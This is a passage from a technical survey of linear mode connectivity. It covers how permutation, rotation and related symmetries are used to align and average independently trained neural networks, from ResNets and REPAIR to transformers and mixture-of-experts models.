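| Three hidden layers of 512 units | CIFAR-10 | about a tenth of the original barrier |
| ResNet-20, standard width | CIFAR-10 | still present |
| ResNet-20, 32 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | zero |
| ResNet-50, standard width | ImageNet | 67% lower |

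All three algorithms reduced the barrier to zero on MNIST. Two wide ResNet-20s were the first independently trained ResNets to be connected without a barrier. On ImageNet, the average of two ResNet-50s reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This required repeated passes over the layers, since a single pass gave an accuracy of only about 7%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also merged five MNIST networks at once. The merged network had a lower test loss than any of the originals (0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153) but slightly lower accuracy (98.3%, compared with 98.5% to 98.7%). This is some support for the strong version of the conjecture, since a single reordering of each network worked for merging all five, but MNIST is a very easy dataset.

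Networks did not align early in training, and the barrier after reordering fell gradually as training went on. The number of possible orders is the same throughout, so having many to choose from isn't enough to align networks. Training also has to bring them to solutions that some order can match.

The method failed in several other cases, including VGG networks on MNIST and simple MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. MNIST is an easy task, so difficulty probably doesn't explain these failures. Architecture also matters because it determines which reorderings are possible. In a ResNet, layers whose outputs are added together must all use the same neuron order. The method also failed on ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier with surprisingly few permutation symmetries. Attention layers in transformers have symmetries beyond reordering.

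### Variance collapse and the REPAIR correction

*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) found that reordering often failed because activations in the averaged network varied less from one input to another with each successive layer. This "variance collapse", as the paper calls it, had little to do with choosing the wrong order. By the last layers of a 35-layer network, the activations were almost constant, so the network could barely distinguish between inputs.

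The cause is that matched units are similar but not identical. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the inputs to the nonlinear function in two matched first-layer units, with equal variance and correlation $\rho$. The averaged unit has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

If the units matched perfectly, $\rho$ would be 1 and the variance would not change. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4 after alignment, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements in VGG and ResNet-50 showed the variance falling more than tenfold by the final layers.

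REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit in the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. In the example above, this multiplies the first-layer unit's variation by about 1.2. The exact version measures the merged network's activations on about 5,000 training images, then builds the corrections into its weights without further training.

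| Network | Dataset | Original accuracy | Reordered and averaged | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | about 77% | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | about 77% | below 1% | 64.2% |

In REPAIR, Jordan and colleagues also trace a disagreement between earlier studies to normalization layers. Singh and Jaggi (2020) lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on ResNet-18 despite using a flexible alignment method, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported a zero barrier for ResNet-20. Standard ResNets use BatchNorm, which rescales activations by fixed amounts after training, so it doesn't correct the shrinkage. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with LayerNorm, which recalculates the scale for each input.

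For ResNet-20 at eight times the standard width, averaging the networks after reordering gave 90.3% accuracy with LayerNorm but only 32.3% with BatchNorm. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

The 67% reduction on ImageNet also depends on such a correction. Those networks used BatchNorm, and Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated its statistics after averaging, which is equivalent to applying part of REPAIR. Both reordering and recalculation are needed, since ResNet-50 networks scored below 1% with only reordering and below 1.4% with only recalculated statistics.

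Jordan and colleagues concede that REPAIR goes beyond the original conjecture, because the corrected network is no longer on the straight line between the two originals. But REPAIR makes only two adjustments per unit, so it could hardly restore 94% accuracy if the averaged units didn't already carry useful information. A low barrier after REPAIR is good evidence that the units correspond, even though it isn't strict linear mode connectivity.

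The correction also helped with networks trained on different data. Following an experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into halves, each dominated by a different 50 classes, and trained one network on each. Many mixtures of the two networks had lower loss on the full test set than either original. The best loss was 1.30, down from 1.73 in the earlier experiment, although part of the improvement came from using better-performing networks.

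### Why wider networks are easier to connect

Studies of reordering have consistently found that wider networks align better. The usual explanation is that a wider layer has more possible orders, so one of them is more likely to work. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a theoretical study of networks with one hidden layer by Zhan, Li and Wu, found a less regular pattern called double descent, in which the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width increases.

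Ito and colleagues cast doubt on the usual explanation with the very wide networks described earlier, which they could average without any reordering. They also tried weight matching on the same networks:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy lost without reordering | Accuracy lost after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times standard width | MNIST | 0.5 points | none |
| Fully connected, 16 times standard width | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
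| VGG-11, 16 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, 32 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. Weight matching made the average worse in three of the four cases. Each figure comes from only three pairs and the results varied a lot, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense if these networks merge by running side by side on mostly separate units. Weight matching lines up the active units of one network with those of the other, which helps only if they are good matches.

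Ainsworth and colleagues' results, by contrast, probably depend on matching, because averaging after reordering worked much better than plain averaging in their main experiments. Their ResNets also used a weight decay of 0.0005, well below the 0.003 that Ito and colleagues used.

Weight decay may also explain why Entezari and colleagues found that width made no difference to the barriers between unaligned VGG and ResNet models. They trained without weight decay and used much narrower networks.

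### Two perfect classifiers that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of networks for which no order works. The task is to classify points $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct answer is "yes" if $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, and "no" otherwise. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units. In the table, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the outputs of the first hidden layer:

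| | First layer, unit 1 | First layer, unit 2 | Second layer, unit 1 | Second layer, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | relu(1 − x₁) | relu(−x₂) | relu(1 − u₁) | relu(u₂) |
| Network B | relu(x₁) | relu(1 + x₂) | relu(u₁) | relu(1 − u₂) |

Each network negates the sum of its two second-layer outputs and outputs "yes" if the result is not negative. Both networks compute the same formula, −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂), which classifies every point correctly. But network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B does the reverse.

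Each layer has two possible orders, so there are four combinations. If B's first layer keeps its order, its weights cancel A's, and the average outputs −1 for every point, which classifies them all as "no". If the two first-layer units swap places, the average outputs −relu(x₁ − x₂), which classifies a point as "yes" whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. In both cases, the order of the second layer makes no difference, and the average misclassifies a quarter of the square.

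A barrier can therefore remain under every reordering even when two networks compute exactly the same function. Reordering moves units only within a layer, and here the matching steps are in different layers. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand and SGD might never find such a pair. They conclude that linear connectivity depends on which solutions SGD tends to find, not just on the architecture.

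### Why the conjecture is almost impossible to disprove

Checking every order is possible only for tiny networks like these. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ possible orders, and ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$. A failed search may therefore have missed a suitable order. For this reason, Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network.

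The conjecture is even harder to refute because it doesn't specify a minimum width. A proof that no reordering of neurons connects two particular ResNets wouldn't rule out a connection between wider ones. And if very wide networks can be averaged with their neurons in any order, the conjecture can be true even if their neurons don't correspond at all.

If better algorithms keep failing to align narrow networks, it becomes more likely that those networks differ in ways that reordering can't fix. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that either their algorithms were missing good orders or narrow networks had other symmetries, but they left the question open.

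### Better results for narrower networks

Later methods showed that at least some of the early failures were due to how the reordering was searched for. Crisostomi used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which allows partial matches between units during the search and converts them to a one-to-one assignment at the end. On ResNet-20 at twice the standard width, with BatchNorm, this method gave a lower barrier than *Git Re-Basin*'s weight matching.

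A larger improvement came from changing the goal of the search. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, do not look for similar neurons. They look for an order in which the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible. If $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the activations in one hidden layer and $W^A$ and $W^B$ are the weights that follow it, they choose the permutation that minimizes the average over inputs of

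$$\lVert W^{A}Pa^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert W^{B}P^{\top}a^{A}\rVert^2.$$

Each term measures how strongly one network's weights respond to the other network's activations. If both are zero, the two networks can run side by side within the merged one, as very wide networks do without any reordering. The table gives average accuracy over three pairs, using the version of the method that measures activations:

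| Network | Dataset | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Reduced interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard width | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, double width | CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times standard width | CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

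The VGG-11 result is the most important because it shows that independent networks of ordinary width can be merged without losing accuracy. After the researchers rescaled the outputs by a constant, the loss at the midpoint was also no higher than the original networks' loss. But their training settings largely follow earlier work on very wide networks, where strong weight decay was necessary, so the method may not work as well on networks trained in other ways. The ResNet-20 results still depend on making the networks much wider.

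This kind of success is not evidence that the networks learned the same features. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also trained one ResNet-20 on five CIFAR-10 classes and another on the remaining five, using the same five output labels for both, and merged them by adding their weights instead of averaging them. The merged network reached 83.3% accuracy on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging on these networks, as one would expect if they had few features in common.

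Another approach removes the need for a search by making the neurons distinguishable before training starts. For example, a designer can fix some of the weights at random constants and use the same constants in every run. Swapping two neurons then generally changes the network's function, because each has its own fixed weights. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this only sometimes allows runs with different random starts to merge without reordering.

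The explanation depends on the inputs a layer receives. A neuron with no access to one pixel can often recover the missing information from neighbouring pixels, so it can still take on the same role as a neuron that has access to it. The fixed weights lead to a consistent order of neurons only if some roles require much larger weights in one neuron than in another, because training tends to favour solutions with small weights.

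Runs of this kind are not fully independent, because they share the fixed weights. Starting two runs from the same random weights usually isn't enough for averaging to work if those weights can change during training. Shared weights that stay fixed continue to influence which role each neuron takes, and can sometimes keep two runs aligned even though the runs have no learned weights in common.

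## Alignment in transformers

Reordering neurons is usually not enough to align two independently trained transformers, because parts of a transformer have no fixed set of neurons to reorder. A transformer represents each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) as a vector of numbers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, a running total called the residual stream.

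In the feed-forward network, a nonlinear function such as relu acts on each neuron separately. Mixing two neurons before relu gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but they cannot be mixed. No such function acts on the separate entries of the residual stream or of the vectors inside an attention head. Two training runs can therefore store the same information there along different directions, and reordering the entries generally cannot turn one set of directions into the other.

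### Changes that leave the function the same

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes to a transformer's weights that preserve the function it computes. The first is reordering the feed-forward neurons with a permutation matrix $P$, which changes the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ to $PW_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$.

With relu, a neuron can also split into two scaled copies, because relu(x) = relu(αx) + relu((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1. This identity does not hold for GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2.

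An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. If each row of $X$ is a token, a block with $h$ heads computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_i^Q(W_i^K)^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)XW_i^VW_i^O .$$

The query and key matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ produce a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The constant $d_k$ is the size of a head. The value and output matrices $W^V$ and $W^O$ determine what information each token passes on. Because the block adds the heads' outputs together, reordering the heads doesn't change the block's output.

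There is much more freedom inside each head. The scores depend only on the product $W^Q(W^K)^{\top}$, so any invertible matrix $M$ can change the two factors without changing the product. The same is true of the values and outputs, with another invertible matrix $N$:

$$W^Q\to W^QM,\quad W^K\to W^K(M^{-1})^{\top},\qquad W^V\to W^VN,\quad W^O\to N^{-1}W^O$$

For example, take a head with two dimensions whose query and key matrices are both the identity, and let $M$ be a quarter turn:

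$$W^Q=W^K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For a rotation, $(M^{-1})^{\top}$ equals $M$, so the new query and key matrices are both $M$. Their product $MM^{\top}$ is still the identity, and the head behaves exactly as before. But averaging the two versions gives

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

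All the scores are halved, so the averaged head spreads its attention too evenly. Swapping the two columns of $M$ before averaging, which gives the only other possible order, doesn't help because the averaged head then ignores the first dimension. Rotating the second version back by 90 degrees repairs the average.

The amount of freedom depends on how the model encodes the positions of tokens. Older transformers add position information to the tokens before the attention block, which leaves all these changes available. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation between queries and keys that depends on the distance between the two tokens. $M$ then cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that $M$ must consist of separate 2×2 blocks of the form

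$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix},$$

each of which rotates and rescales one pair of dimensions. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the adjustable numbers in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. The values and outputs keep their full freedom. Tran and colleagues also prove that, apart from exceptional cases, a rotary attention block has no other symmetries.

The last change rotates the whole residual stream. Before each block reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the token's vector. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector $z$ by its length and multiplies it by a constant. A rotation $O$ doesn't change the length, so

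$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Oz)=O\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z).$$

With tokens as columns, an orthogonal matrix $O$ can rotate the residual stream without changing the network's output if every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $OW$ and every matrix that reads from it becomes $WO^{\top}$. The same $O$ must apply throughout the network because every layer uses the same stream. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so models that use it must first be rewritten with RMSNorm. The rewritten weights are not quite the ones that training produced, so Tran and colleagues describe the result as a variant of linear mode connectivity.

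### Aligning two whole transformers

Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four random seeds, and two GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus. They trained every network from its own random initialization, so none of the weights came from a shared checkpoint. All the networks had 6 layers, with a residual stream of 256 dimensions in the vision transformers and 512 in the language models.

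They compared three ways to align a pair. Activation matching, which they took from earlier work by Verma and Elbayad (2024), pairs units that respond alike. Weight matching uses no data and repeats three steps:

1. Find the rotation of the residual stream that brings the two networks' weights closest together.
2. Match the attention heads by comparing their query-key products and their value-output products.
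3. Match the feed-forward neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights.

The first step finds the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimizes $\lVert R_A-R_BO\rVert_F^2$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ collect the weights connected to the two residual streams. The exact solution comes from the singular vectors of $R_B^{\top}R_A$. The steps need repeating because the best $O$ and the best order of the heads and neurons depend on each other. On the vision transformers, the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

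Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the training loss of mixtures near the midpoint. Theus and colleagues also ran a version of it that could reorder the dimensions of the residual stream but not rotate them. They measured all barriers on test data:

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2-style, BookCorpus |
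|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering removed much of the barrier, but only rotation brought it to zero for the vision transformers. Weight matching with rotations used no data, yet it did about as well as learned matching without rotations.

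The language models were not fully connected, since the barrier was 0.41, well above zero. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, this barrier means that the average probability of the correct token falls by about a third. Plain averaging is far worse, lowering that probability by a factor of about 77. The result comes from a single pair of models.

It is not entirely clear how the mixtures treat attention heads. Theus and colleagues match heads by the products of their matrices and do not align the separate matrices inside each head. Tran and colleagues criticize this omission. If the mixtures average the separate matrices, misalignment inside the heads may account for part of the remaining barrier. If they average the products instead, a mixture may not have the same architecture as the original networks, because each head in the language models has 64 dimensions and the average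 of two products can need up to 128.

Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of different widths, using a rectangular $O$ to place a 256-dimensional stream inside a 512-dimensional one. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and the barrier disappeared only when they restricted the path to mixtures weighted towards the larger one. Like the lopsided merges of Qwen models, this is weak evidence that the two networks correspond.

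The two GPT-2-style models are the largest language models in these studies that researchers trained entirely separately and brought close to linear connection. Based on the reported dimensions, each has roughly 45 million weights if its input and output layers share a matrix, as in the original GPT-2. Verma and Elbayad had earlier lowered but not removed the barriers between BERT models with different random starts. Wang found no barrier between base and instruct models with up to 8 billion weights, without aligning them. The evidence that independently trained language models can be connected therefore comes from models over a hundred times smaller than those for which connection through shared ancestry is well established.

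### Matching experts before neurons

Experiments on larger transformers have mostly retrained only part of the network. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, studied models in which several small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace a single large one. For each token, a gate gives expert $i$ a score $s_i(x)=W_ix+b_i$, and the layer outputs a weighted sum:

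$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(s_1(x),\dots,s_n(x)\big)\,E_i(x)$$

Sparse mixture-of-experts layers run only the few experts with the highest scores. In both sparse and dense versions, reordering the experts along with their gate weights doesn't change the layer's output, and neither does reordering the neurons inside each expert along with their weights.

The experts have to be matched before their neurons, since matching neurons is useful only between experts with the same role. But the experts' weights are hard to compare while their neurons are in different orders. Tran and colleagues therefore compare $A^{\top}A$, where $A$ is an expert's first weight matrix. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this product, because $(PA)^{\top}(PA)=A^{\top}A$ for any permutation matrix $P$. They treat the second matrix similarly, solve an assignment problem to pair the experts, and then match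 the neurons within each pair. Pairing the experts by their gate weights instead worked about as well.

They took a pretrained transformer, replaced one or more of its feed-forward networks with randomly initialized expert layers, and trained only those layers. Everything else stayed frozen at its values from the shared checkpoint. These were the barriers for a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on the One Billion Word dataset:

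| Layers with new experts | Before full alignment | After matching experts and neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.14 to 0.86 (experts left unmatched) | 0.004 to 0.007 |
| All layers | 3.9 to 6.2 (plain averaging) | 0.57 to 1.17 |

Matching the experts clearly matters, but the near-zero barriers in the first row are weak evidence about independent networks. Almost all the weights in each pair were identical, and a transformer can often work reasonably well even with a damaged feed-forward network. In a separate test on text classifiers, Tran and colleagues reset one ordinary feed-forward network and retrained with different seeds. Plain averaging already gave barriers below 0.002. They acknowledge that such models may have stayed near the original solution.

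When every layer had new experts, the aligned models were not linearly connected. The barrier between them was 0.57 to 1.17, which cuts the average probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.2. Even these models shared their attention blocks and embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors).

The paper is inconsistent about whether the new experts started from different random weights. The main text describes the models as independently initialized, but an appendix says they started from identical random initializations. The results are more consistent with different initializations, because Kwok and colleagues found that reordering neurons did not help when two runs had diverged from the same initialization.

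### Retraining attention blocks

In the 2026 attention study, Tran and colleagues again started from a shared checkpoint, this time resetting and retraining the attention blocks. They used vision transformers, BERT, GPT-2 and small Llama models, with additive and rotary position encodings. Their method uses only the weights. It first matches the heads, then finds the best allowed transformation within each one. For feed-forward networks, it uses ordinary weight matching.

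| Parts reset and retrained | Small datasets | Large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First attention block | connected | connected |
| All attention blocks | connected | connected |
| First attention block and its feed-forward network | connected | connected, apparently except on ImageNet |
| All attention blocks and feed-forward networks | connected | not connected |

The large datasets were ImageNet and three collections of text, including One Billion Word. Even in the last row, the retrained parts were the attention blocks and feed-forward networks, so the embeddings appear to have come from the shared checkpoint. Shared embeddings probably help keep two residual streams in the same coordinates, much as fixed random weights can keep neurons in the same order. So none of these pairs was fully independent, and most shared a large part of their trained weights.

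The failures on large datasets are still informative, because the search found no connection even though the models had a head start. But it may have missed one, particularly because, as Tran and colleagues point out, nobody has identified all the symmetries of a deep transformer. Their method also used only the weights, and learned matching did much better than weight matching on the fully independent language models.

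In a smaller experiment where only the first attention block differed, matching the heads without transforming them internally left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. Rotating each head as well reduced this to 10% to 16%, and allowing other invertible transformations reduced it to 7% to 12%.

The two position encodings gave similar results in this experiment. On CIFAR-10, for example, 8.7% of the barrier remained with added encodings and 9.2% with rotary ones. According to the study's abstract, however, connectivity depends crucially on the position encoding.

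### Why flexible alignment is weaker evidence

A successful alignment is weaker evidence that two networks have something in common when more kinds of transformation are allowed. A permutation pairs individual neurons. A rotation can match each coordinate in one network to a combination of all the coordinates in the other, but it preserves vector lengths and the angles between vectors. A general invertible matrix need not preserve either, so two features at right angles in one network could correspond to nearly parallel features in the other. Kornblith and colleagues identified this problem in similarity measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation.

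Researchers can also fit flexible transformations to the result they want. A rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has 130,816 free continuous parameters, while a permutation has none. Learned matching tunes these parameters so that the mixed network performs well. A low barrier may then partly reflect this fitting, as with curved paths trained to connect two networks.

This concern applies mainly to the last part of the improvement. For the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, weight matching had already reduced the barrier from 1.69 to 0.36 without using the training loss. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching kept almost the same order of heads and neurons and changed the rotation slightly. The same rotation must also apply to every layer and cannot change what either network computes by itself, and the barrier stayed at zero on test images. It is hard to see how two unrelated networks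 could meet all these conditions.

Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which blend neurons instead of pairing them. These improved the mixtures near the midpoint but generally changed the function of the network being aligned. Success with this method is even weaker evidence, because the aligned network is no longer the one that training produced.

Researchers can address this problem by measuring how much the same search lowers the barrier between networks with little in common, such as networks trained on unrelated tasks. If the barrier fell nearly as much for those pairs, the alignment would be weak evidence of shared features. Theus and colleagues aligned only networks trained on the same task, so their results lack this baseline. Allowing only permutations would be a worse solution, because the test would miss matches between runs that store the same information along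 rotated directions.

Greater flexibility also makes failures harder to interpret, because the search can fail in more ways. When Theus and colleagues ran learned matching without first running weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data, whereas the usual starting point brought it to zero within one or two.

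## What a successful alignment shows about shared features

Reordering one network's neurons can remove the barrier between it and an independent network for two reasons. The matched neurons may do similar jobs, so averaging them changes little, or the averaged network may contain two unrelated networks running side by side. Both cases occur, and because the barrier is about zero in both, researchers have to look at the activations inside the averaged network to tell them apart.

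### Averaged weights that produce averaged features

Zhou, Yang and colleagues did this in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*. They say that two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, in every layer $\ell$ and for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)=\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

for some positive number $c$. This is the cross-task linearity found in siblings fine-tuned on different tasks, except that the activations need to match only in direction, not in length.

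The experiments covered siblings and independent networks aligned by reordering neurons. The aligned pairs were fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20s at 32 times the standard width. The measure was the cosine similarity, for each test image, between the mixed network's activations and the same mixture of the two original networks' activations. It was close to 1 in almost every layer, whether one network contributed 25%, 50% or 75% of the mixture. The two original networks' activations were clearly less similar to each other, so the result doesn't come from averaging two identical sets of activations.

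If the property holds at the output, the barrier is low. When both networks classify an image correctly, the right class has the highest score in both outputs, and therefore in any mixture of them. The mixture can be wrong only where at least one network is wrong, so if each network's error is at most $\epsilon$, the mixed network's error is at most $2\epsilon$.

To see why the property might hold, take the midpoint and suppose it already holds for the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ entering a layer with weights $W_A$ and $W_B$. The averaged network then computes

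$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2}=\tfrac14\big(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B+W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A\big).$$

The terms $W_Ah_A$ and $W_Bh_B$ are what each network computes by itself. The other two are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. The result equals the average of the two networks' own values if the cross terms add up to the same total as the other two:

$$W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A=W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)=0.$$

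Zhou, Yang and colleagues call this condition commutativity. It holds if the weights or the activations are identical, but also if both weight matrices map the difference between the activations to the same output. The aligned networks differed substantially in both weights and activations, while the mismatch in this equation was negligible by comparison.

They also need ReLU to act almost linearly, so that applying it before or after mixing gives nearly the same result. This condition is less informative about shared features. Ito and colleagues calculated that the two results have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 even for two unrelated, random, high-dimensional vectors.

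Commutativity is better evidence, because it means one network's weights can use the other's activations. Zhou, Yang and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the activations from one network's early layers into the later layers of the other. The combined network worked without any trainable layer in between, which would be hard to explain if the matched units had unrelated roles.

### Weight matching aligns the strongest directions

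One might expect weight matching to make two networks' weights nearly equal. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* shows that it doesn't:

| Network | Dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Rise in loss at the midpoint | Rise predicted from closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 0.17 | 7.52 |
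| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 122 | 100 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 81 | 65 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Reordering reduced the distance by only 7% to 20%. The last column estimates the rise in loss from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends, an estimate that should be accurate if the networks are close. For three of the four pairs, it is far too high. (A negative rise means that the average had a lower loss than the originals.)

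The paper explains the low barriers by writing each weight matrix as a sum of components, $W=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$. Component $i$ measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $s_i$, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. The explanation then has three steps:

1. Ten networks trained from different seeds had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, so they differed mainly in their directions. Reordering neurons can change the directions but not the singular values.
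2. Minimizing the distance between two networks is equivalent to maximizing, over all layers, the sum of $s_i^As_j^B\,(u_i^A\cdot Pu_j^B)(v_i^A\cdot P'v_j^B)$, where $P$ and $P'$ reorder the layer's output and input units. Components with large singular values count most, so the search mainly aligns those.
3. The activations entering a hidden layer point mostly along the input directions of its largest components. Aligning these components therefore makes the layers' outputs similar, even if the remaining components are unrelated.

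For example, suppose each network's matrix has one component of size 10 and 300 components of size 1. If the two networks' components point in unrelated directions, the squared distance between the matrices is 2 × (100 + 300) = 800. Aligning the large component reduces this to 600, so the distance falls by only 13%. But the two layers now give the same output for an input along that component.

Bürgin and colleagues give a related reason why weight distance can mislead. If a layer's inputs vary within only a few dimensions, the weights can differ freely in all the others without changing the layer's output on real data.

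Weight matching only partly aligned the directions. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, the score for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 rose from near zero to at most about 0.2. Activation matching gave similar results. A low barrier after weight matching is therefore evidence that two networks share some of their strongest directions, but it reveals little about the weaker ones. The barrier can be low even if some neurons have no near-identical counterpart in the other network.

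A reordering learned by gradient descent to lower the midpoint loss doesn't support even this much. For ResNet-20, the loss rose by 0.12 with the learned order, slightly less than with weight matching, but the distance between the networks stayed at 711 and the alignment score was 0.01. The paper suggests that this search exploits the shape of the loss landscape near the midpoint. The search may also have found an order in which the two networks interfere little with each other.

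### Two networks running side by side

The same expansion has another simple solution. If the cross terms $W_Ah_B$ and $W_Bh_A$ are both zero, only the two networks' own computations remain:

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2}=\tfrac14\big(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B\big).$$

This is half the average of the two networks' values. If relu again acts almost linearly, the next layer receives both sets of activations and halves them again. At layer $\ell$, the averaged network contains the sum of the two networks' activations divided by $2^{\ell}$. The final output is a scaled-down version of an ensemble's output, which is why rescaling it was enough to remove the loss barrier in very wide networks. Adding the weights instead of averaging them avoids the shrinkage.

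Ito and colleagues call the absence of cross terms reciprocal orthogonality. It held in their very wide networks, although commutativity did not. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai aim for it in their search for low interference.

The most revealing test of that search merged a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. Both had ten outputs, so each output of the merged network stood for a digit and a type of clothing. After one network was reordered and the weights were added, the merged network's outputs had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the ensemble's, and it was almost as accurate. The merge worked because the two networks didn't interfere with each other. They may share simple edge detectors, but they have little reason to share the features that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a shirt from a coat.

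The two mechanisms make different predictions about the inside of the merged network:

| Measurement | Shared features | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the cross terms | equal to the total of the networks' own terms | near zero |
| Activations in layer 4 of the plain average, without normalization | about the average of the originals | about one-eighth of that average |
| Contributions of A and B in layer 4 when A supplies 75% of the weights | 3 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
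| Joining A's early layers to B's later layers | works | should fail, because B barely responds to A's activations |

Side-by-side networks also satisfy layerwise linear feature connectivity at the midpoint, because its definition allows rescaling. Zhou, Yang and colleagues also tested unequal mixtures, which are more informative. They found that the property still held and that the factor $c$ was usually close to 1, so their aligned networks were probably not running side by side. A pair could also share some features and keep others separate.

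Weight matching improved the average of two VGG-11s trained on the same images. But in all three tests where Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai merged networks trained on different data, it gave lower accuracy than leaving the neurons in their existing order. So weight matching, unlike the search for low interference, seems to depend on similar features, which makes its successes better evidence of convergence.

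### One order for a pair or for every network

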